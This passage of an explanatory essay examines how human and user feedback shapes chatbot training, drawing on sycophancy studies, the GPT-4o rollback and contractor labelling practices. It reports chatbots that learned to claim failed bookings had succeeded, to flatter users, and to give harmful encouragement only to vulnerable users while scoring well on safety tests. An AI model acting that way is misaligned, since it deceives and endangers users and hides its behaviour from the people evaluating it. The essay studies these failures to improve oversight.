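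Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and letting it reason before answering. They also gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the original training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation. That is a fair point about some raters, but a company would normally try to give a model the document it has to answer questions about. The experiment is still useful as an extreme case of what happens when nothing in training can reward the truth, but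 it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### Training on users' approval

Ratings from users cost developers nothing, and they are even easier to exploit than ratings from paid workers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that had already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

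In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the chatbot learned to give it. It also learned to play down the risks of harmful choices users were considering, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

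The researchers then changed the therapy-like setting so that only a small minority of users responded well to harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else normal advice. In an example with invented rates, ordinary users approve 80% of honest replies and 20% of harmful ones, while vulnerable users approve 40% of honest replies and 90% of harmful ones. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart then gets the most approval by giving honest replies to ordinary users and harmful ones to vulnerable users, however few of them there are.

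| What the chatbot does | Approvals from 98 ordinary users | Approvals from 2 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 78.4 | 0.8 | 79.2 |
| Harmful to everyone | 19.6 | 1.8 | 21.4 |
| Harmful only to the vulnerable | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

The third policy gets the most approval. A company tracking total approval would see a one-point improvement, and a reviewer who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

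The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved their scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

The simulation made vulnerable users easy to recognise by including hints in their backgrounds that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such hints, but chatbots increasingly keep profiles of them and remember past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of an imaginary user. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while somebody else's profile made little difference.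 This shows that models respond to personal details, but it doesn't show that companies have trained them to exploit vulnerable people.

The same tests suggest that developers can largely prevent inappropriate agreement. Without a profile, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to almost 48% across models. Adding the profile raised the rate by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The companies don't disclose enough about their training to show whether better human feedback explains the difference.

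### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the clearest public case of user approval contributing to a fault in a widely used chatbot. The company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its chatbot with several reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

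Giving user approval more weight in training can lead a model to favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main training signal and 5 from users, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

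OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the update and the company measured their ratings, choices and usage. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the update.

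The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, partly from users' feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would block launches over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to feedback from staff who try out the model, and let volunteers test some updates early. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

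The A/B tests and the training both relied on whether users liked an answer at the time, so a model trained to please users was likely to pass the tests. The staff instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, and noticed something the test results did not show.

The episode therefore supports both sides of the argument about human feedback, since one kind helped cause the fault and another gave a warning. But the warning came from OpenAI's own specialists, so it is weaker evidence for employing large numbers of contractors to compare answers. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fault that signal caused.

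### Ratings with no preference behind them

A more radical objection is that some ratings don't express a preference at all. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research going back to the 1960s that found people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. When researchers asked the same political questions months later, many people's answers were close to random.

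A rating of a model's reply may express a real preference. It may also be a non-attitude, meaning an answer given only because the task requires one. It may be a preference constructed on the spot, which would have been different if the question had drawn attention to something else. Or it may come from a faulty measurement, for example when the rater hasn't read the reply.

The researchers looked for these by searching PRISM for cases in which one participant rated the same reply to the same message more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as faulty measurements and only 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

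These proportions don't describe ratings in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also classified each case by their own reading, and counted greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine a reason to prefer one. But there may have been a reason, since PRISM participants often rated several replies side by side. A plain greeting might score 100 beside a bad reply and 50 beside a better one.

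A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful different requests are. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and 70.8% were within 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Another pair was less close in meaning. It matched a question about the degrees that senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold with one about where its chief executive studied, which a rater could reasonably find more intrusive.

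The most worrying result for safety is that inconsistent raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But consistent raters don't necessarily have good judgment. Someone who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and a few such raters could produce part of the difference in harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve models.

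If half of a group of raters calls a reply harmful and half calls it harmless, showing raters some replies twice can help a developer tell whether they really disagree or have no preference. It can also expose carelessness.

| What lies behind the split | Two different people agree | The same person agrees with her earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps with settled views | 50% | 95% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% |

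A single round of ratings looks the same in both cases. A second round should come late enough that people have forgotten their first answers, and it should include some reworded questions. Someone who gives the same answer to an identical question but a different answer to a reworded one has probably constructed a preference. Repetition can't detect raters who consistently understand the question differently, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting, so the developer has to ask them what they meant.

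Repeating one question in twenty for these tests adds only about 5% to the number of ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small repeated set would be useful.

Their argument matters most for questions about values and culture, where proponents say human feedback is most necessary, but it doesn't show that people lack settled views on these questions. If 30 people from one community object to a reply and still object a month later, their judgment is stable and a developer should take it seriously. If their answers change at random, hiring 300 more people who answer just as randomly would mostly waste money. Random answers tend to cancel out, so the greater danger is a bias that raters share, such as the more permissive judgments of inconsistent raters.

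### Ways to make the feedback better

Better judging could reduce sycophancy considerably. In another test, Sharma and colleagues asked a model for 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception. When Claude 2's reward model selected one reply for each, about 75% of its selections for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. A perfect judge would have cut this to about 25%, because a few of the replies corrected the user anyway.

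Clearer instructions are the easiest improvement to make. When Sharma and colleagues added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversations their reward model scored, the model selected less sycophantic replies. They did not test this instruction on human raters, who may not respond to it as well.

Written grading criteria can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 admirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony included avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that used these criteria. The model's inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite quality. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the difference sometimes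 went the other way. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove the problem if the written criteria reward agreement.

No experiment here varied the time limit, so none shows whether giving raters more time would help. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from judges who had no time limit, yet training against it still made wrong answers more convincing. Those judges hadn't seen the whole passage either, but they had other information to help them check an argument, which the reward model lacked. Extra time helps only if the system being trained can use what the rater finds.

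Specialist raters can check more, and the warning from OpenAI's testers is some evidence for using them. But the students in the programming study also had relevant skills, and they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Medical experts often disagree about what makes a good reply, as the three psychiatrists did.

Another approach is to give raters AI tools that make answers easier to check. Such a tool might break a task into smaller questions, point out possible errors, write tests for a program, or have two models argue opposite sides. In the programming study, one wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Its chance of passing five official tests picked at random is roughly 0.268⁵, or about 1 in 700, so an AI assistant that wrote tests of that quality could expose such a program in seconds.

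However, the official tests were good because people had written them without a time limit. An AI assistant might miss the same unusual cases as the model that wrote the program, and a rater who trusts an unreliable assistant could become easier to fool. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance hasn't tested it on errors that mislead people. They also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their model.

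Developers can also give less weight to immediate approval. A user who rates a booking after the trip will know whether the ticket existed, so a delayed rating would remove the reward for lying about it. Delay works less well for flattery, because the user may never discover the harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research that links sycophantic AI to dependence, and a dependent user may keep coming back and report being satisfied. OpenAI's two accounts give no results for its plan to favour long-term satisfaction, so it isn't clear that the plan would detect this harm.

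## Workers' reports and studies of how labels are made

Someone who rushes through a comparison of two replies about ibuprofen, or asks a chatbot which is better, still produces a preference label, and that label looks the same in the dataset as a pharmacist's considered choice. Workers have described how they make these labels, and a few studies have measured what makes labels more accurate.

### A survey of 160 American data workers

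The research on North American data workers that Molly White cites appears to be *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The union organises people who work for Google's parent company directly or through contractors. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union released the results on 30 September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

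Some employers give workers an average estimated time for each task. More than half of the respondents who had such estimates said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. Among all respondents, 87% said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics, and some who rated AI replies were frustrated that they couldn't give detailed feedback that might have improved the tool. TechTarget's *Google union organizer on AI job impact, working conditions* reports that some raters who missed quotas were suspended automatically and had to go through a long process to return.

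AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that these conditions make AI systems riskier. Their argument requires that hurried or untrained workers produce worse labels, and that those labels produce worse models. The survey provides workers' opinions on the first step, but nobody checked the labels. It provides no information on the second, because nobody tested a model trained on the labels.

The sample also probably overrepresents unhappy workers, because the organisers tested the survey on union members, then advertised it on social media and through worker networks. A random sample of 160 would give the 87% figure a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but that calculation does not apply when people choose to take part. The organisers also have an interest in the findings. One aim stated on the form for TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* is to support organisations "working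 to build worker power".

Still, people who do a task every day are well placed to know whether they have enough time for it. They usually can't see what happens to their labels afterwards. A developer might discard the hasty ones or average several people's judgments. If models improve even with labels made under these conditions, then either such precautions work, the labels are better than the workers fear, or the labels matter less than proponents of human feedback believe.

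### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published two articles about OpenAI's contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate its replies. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the reviewer of each conversation summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several possible replies and scores them from one to seven. Reviewers are meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to talk as if it were human.

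This is good evidence that a leading developer still pays for human feedback on a chatbot already in public use. It also shows people working to reduce a fault that users' thumbs-up ratings had probably encouraged in GPT-4o. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Anthropic reviews only the conversations of users who have turned on a setting that allows this.

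Lily's reviewers mainly judge how helpful a reply is and whether its manner is suitable. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that they flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, and that safety checks are separate. A courteous reply with a slightly wrong maximum dose of ibuprofen could therefore score seven. Other teams may well check the facts, but a developer can truthfully say that people review its chatbot's answers even if those reviewers don't check for the most dangerous errors.

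Protecting users' privacy can make the reviewers' job harder. OpenAI removes identifying details before reviewers see a conversation, though it admits that some get through. Reviewers also receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include a location. Without a location, even a reviewer who knows Tanzanian pharmacies might not realise that the woman asking about ibuprofen lives in Tanzania.

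### Contractors who use AI to do the work

The second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on more internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Another document forbids people who review other contractors' work to use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation.

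All three contractors said reviewers were told not to use AI, and two said people had lost work for using it. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it prohibits contractors from using language models to complete projects and removes anyone it catches.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person said they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training.

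These claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI contractors rate real conversations and try to reduce sycophancy | Internal documents |
| Projects can include more than 10,000 contractors | One internal document |
| Reviewers may not use AI | An internal document and three anonymous contractors |
| Contractors have been dismissed for using AI | Two anonymous contractors, an apparent termination letter and Mercor's statement about its policy |
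| Project Lily's guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves | One anonymous reviewer |
| A contractor sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose | That contractor's own anonymous account, not linked to OpenAI |

None of this shows how common AI use is. One contractor said they saw people using AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% of them or 20%. The number of dismissals is a poor measure because it depends on how well reviewers detect AI use.

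AI use is probably easier to detect in written work than in ratings. The documents tell reviewers not to rely on AI-detection software, and contractors said they look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. A preference label is a single click, with no wording to examine. A rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better and waits a minute before clicking leaves hardly any trace.

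Secret AI use is especially harmful when a developer needs human labels to correct AI ones. In the earlier example of Xia and colleagues' method, the AI judge chose the longer reply 70% of the time and people chose it 55% of the time. If 40% of the supposedly human labels came from the same judge, people would appear to choose the longer reply 61% of the time. The developer would remove only 9 of the 15 percentage points of bias but believe it had removed them all.

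Deliberate sabotage is less worrying if many people judge the same material. The contractor who admitted to sabotage doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. If 99 of 100 raters choose the better reply 80% of the time and one always chooses the worse, the better reply still gets about 79% of the votes. But if a project's only Swahili rater is the saboteur, every Swahili label is wrong.

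### Checking a machine's suggestions

Some companies openly use AI to suggest labels and pay people to correct them. This is faster than labelling from scratch, but people may accept errors they would not have made on their own. This is called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to each read ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong figures.

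The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others could reject it without doing so. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

| What differed | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
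| Having to supply the right figure | Yes | Fewer wrong suggestions rejected, but also fewer right ones; accuracy 68%, against 66% without this requirement |
| First three suggestions all right or all wrong | Yes | No meaningful effect |
| Chance of a bonus | Yes | No meaningful effect |
| Attitude to AI | No | Sceptics were more accurate |
| Time spent | No | Almost no simple correlation with accuracy; slower workers more accurate after adjusting for other factors |

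The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, because people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took more effort. This is correct, but it omits that overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work made people less likely to reject wrong suggestions, but also less likely to reject right ones, and these two effects cancelled out in the researchers' fuller statistical model.

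Stable average accuracy can hide a safety problem. Suppose an AI labels 99 of 100 replies about medicines correctly but misses the one that recommends a dangerous combination. A reviewer who becomes less willing to change the AI's labels will make fewer needless changes to the 99, so overall accuracy may rise even as more dangerous replies get through.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't measure whether the suggestions made people less accurate. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a company would normally accept. Reviewers may pay less attention when errors are rare.

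The finding about sceptics is less certain than the randomised results, because fewer than half of the participants had answered the earlier survey about their attitudes, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. If the finding holds, a company that recruits people because they are keen on AI could be choosing reviewers who miss more of the AI's mistakes.

The bonus was a weak test of whether better pay improves labels, because a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee. In earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues, some studies found that paying for performance increased effort, while others found no effect, and higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels. These findings count against assuming that higher pay will make the same person label more accurately. Higher pay could still help by attracting more skilled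 people or persuading them to stay, but a single short task can't test either effect.

The timing results don't show whether the survey respondents' complaint about deadlines is correct either. Participants chose how long to spend, and a person may take longer because a table is difficult. To test the complaint, researchers would have to assign different time limits at random and compare the labels.

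### Feedback, training and the design of the task

Training and feedback seem more promising, because people can't reliably apply a rule they don't understand. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of workers at IBM for about a year. The workers wrote conversations to test chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. They came up with difficult questions, checked which passages were relevant and corrected the chatbot's answers.

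Seven internal workers could message the researchers or meet them by video. Another 40 worked for an outside company, and all their instructions, questions and feedback went through an intermediary. In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The researchers gave both groups feedback and examples, then compared their later work.

| Measure after feedback | Direct contact | Contact through an intermediary |
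|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Answers corrected per conversation | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages per conversation | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Conversations accepted on review | 87% | 69% |

Part of the gap comes from the length of the conversations. The internal workers corrected about 92% of the chatbot's answers and the external workers about 71%, a smaller relative difference than between 7.0 and 3.0. But the external company had rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations before this comparison, so the gap may have been larger in the original work.

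The study can't isolate the effect of feedback because the internal workers also had more experience and received an hourly wage, while the external workers were paid only for accepted conversations. Internal workers also did the final reviewing, so they were partly judging their own group's work. They reported taking at least 45 minutes per conversation, while most external workers reported taking less. That could reflect better guidance, but the difference in pay would also be expected to have this effect.

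Reviewers also accepted 72% of conversations written entirely by a language model, slightly more than they accepted from the external workers. The model's conversations drew on fewer passages, but the comparison suggests that human work may not be much better than a model's when it is done at a distance from the people who need it. Rosenthal and colleagues didn't train chatbots on the different sets, so they can't show whether the gap would affect a chatbot's behaviour.

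Direct contact also helped the researchers improve their instructions. The internal workers told the researchers what confused them, and the researchers used these comments to improve the guidelines and video tutorials for the external workers, whose conversations showed many of the same problems. An intermediary might not pass such feedback on to the researchers.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend letting workers report ambiguous cases early and requiring them to pass a test with known answers before they start. They say the more common practice is to send out written instructions, allow no questions and check quality only at the end. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, also note that crowdwork platforms keep work fast and cheap by providing little context or training. Many of the 23 task designers they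 interviewed thought there was a trade-off between warning workers about disturbing material and data quality.

Policing contractors' use of AI can conflict with training them. According to the documents Cox obtained, reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect them, because the explanation would make AI use easier to hide. The rule also keeps honest contractors who come under suspicion from learning what was wrong with their work.

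The design of a labelling task can affect the trained model even if nobody cheats. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people labelled offensive language and hate speech using five designs of the same task. The share labelled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%. On a measure that weights both kinds of answer equally, models trained on the labels scored between 77% and 80% for offensive language and between 68% and 70% for hate speech. The differences in labelling carried through to the models, but the effect was modest.

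### What a company loses when its workers leave

Written guidelines can't cover every case. Suppose raters keep seeing replies that give the correct maximum dose of ibuprofen but don't ask which tablets the user has already taken. They ask a supervisor, who tells them to mark such replies as unsafe. If nobody adds that decision to the guidelines, it exists only in old messages and the memories of the people who were there. New raters may mark the same reply as safe, and the model will learn from contradictory labels.

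Turnover makes this more likely. Respondents to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three years. Suppose new raters mislabel 15% of unusual cases in their first three months and 5% after that. If turnover is gradual and a quarter of the team is always new, the overall error rate is 7.5%. If a company replaces everyone at once, the rate is 15% for three months, or perhaps higher, because no experienced colleagues are left to teach the newcomers.

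On 16 April 2026, the outsourcing company Sama announced that it was making more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant after Meta gave notice that it would end its contract there (Arends, 2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*). Sama had supplied people to train Meta's AI systems, including those in its Ray-Ban glasses. One of the dismissed workers, given the pseudonym Grace, had been with Sama for more than a decade.

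Grace said managers blamed the lost contract on a Swedish newspaper's February investigation, which had revealed that the glasses captured intimate recordings. She said Meta emptied the workers' task queues around midnight on the day the story appeared. If so, the workers would have had little chance to pass on what they knew. Neither company responded to Arends before publication.

Arends reports no measurement of any effect on Meta's models. The work might have moved to another supplier, whose workers then made more mistakes, or Meta might no longer have needed it. Meta could give any new workers cases that Sama's staff had already labelled, then check where the two groups disagreed and which was right.

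Developers can preserve some knowledge when workers leave by training newcomers on old labels, which record past decisions. Experience also loses value when the rules change. If Project Lily's guidelines do keep changing, a veteran who follows last month's version could be less reliable than a newcomer who has read only the current one. Experience is probably most useful where the rules are stable but the cases are hard to judge.

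Job insecurity can also discourage workers from pointing out problems. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, cites media reports from September 2025 that workers improving Google's Gemini models for the contractor GlobalLogic were fired after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Although those concerns weren't about the labels, workers who see colleagues fired after complaining may be slower to report that a guideline is producing dangerous answers.

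### More people or more independent judgment

Adding reviewers improves labels only if the reviewers are likely to be right and don't all make the same mistakes. The experiment by Beck and colleagues gives catch rates for different kinds of error. If five reviewers voted independently, each with the same chance of catching an error, their majority decisions would look like this:

| Error in the suggestion | One reviewer catches it | A majority of five catches it |
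|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% | 96% |
| Figure for the wrong year or type of emission | 77% | 92% |
| Figure that breaks the labelling rules | 31% | 18% |

Adding four reviewers helps catch easy errors but makes the majority vote worse at catching difficult ones, because most reviewers misunderstand the rule. The percentages come from a few tables, so the figures are uncertain, but the same would happen with any error that most reviewers miss. For a reply about medicines in Tanzania, one careful pharmacist could be more useful than five people who have never been inside a Tanzanian pharmacy.

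The gains in the first two rows also depend on reviewers judging independently. If all five accept the same AI suggestion without thinking, or secretly ask the same chatbot, the company has paid five people for one machine's judgment. They will agree perfectly, so a developer that measures quality by inter-rater agreement will think the labels are excellent. Beck and colleagues warn that this measure can overestimate quality when reviewers have seen the same suggestions.

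A developer could test whether reviewers are checking the AI's suggestions by hiding those suggestions on a random tenth of the cases. If reviewers agree with the AI far less often on those cases than on the rest, they have been following its suggestions more than checking them. The test wouldn't catch reviewers who consult a chatbot of their own, but it would cost little and be more informative than a count of the reviewers.
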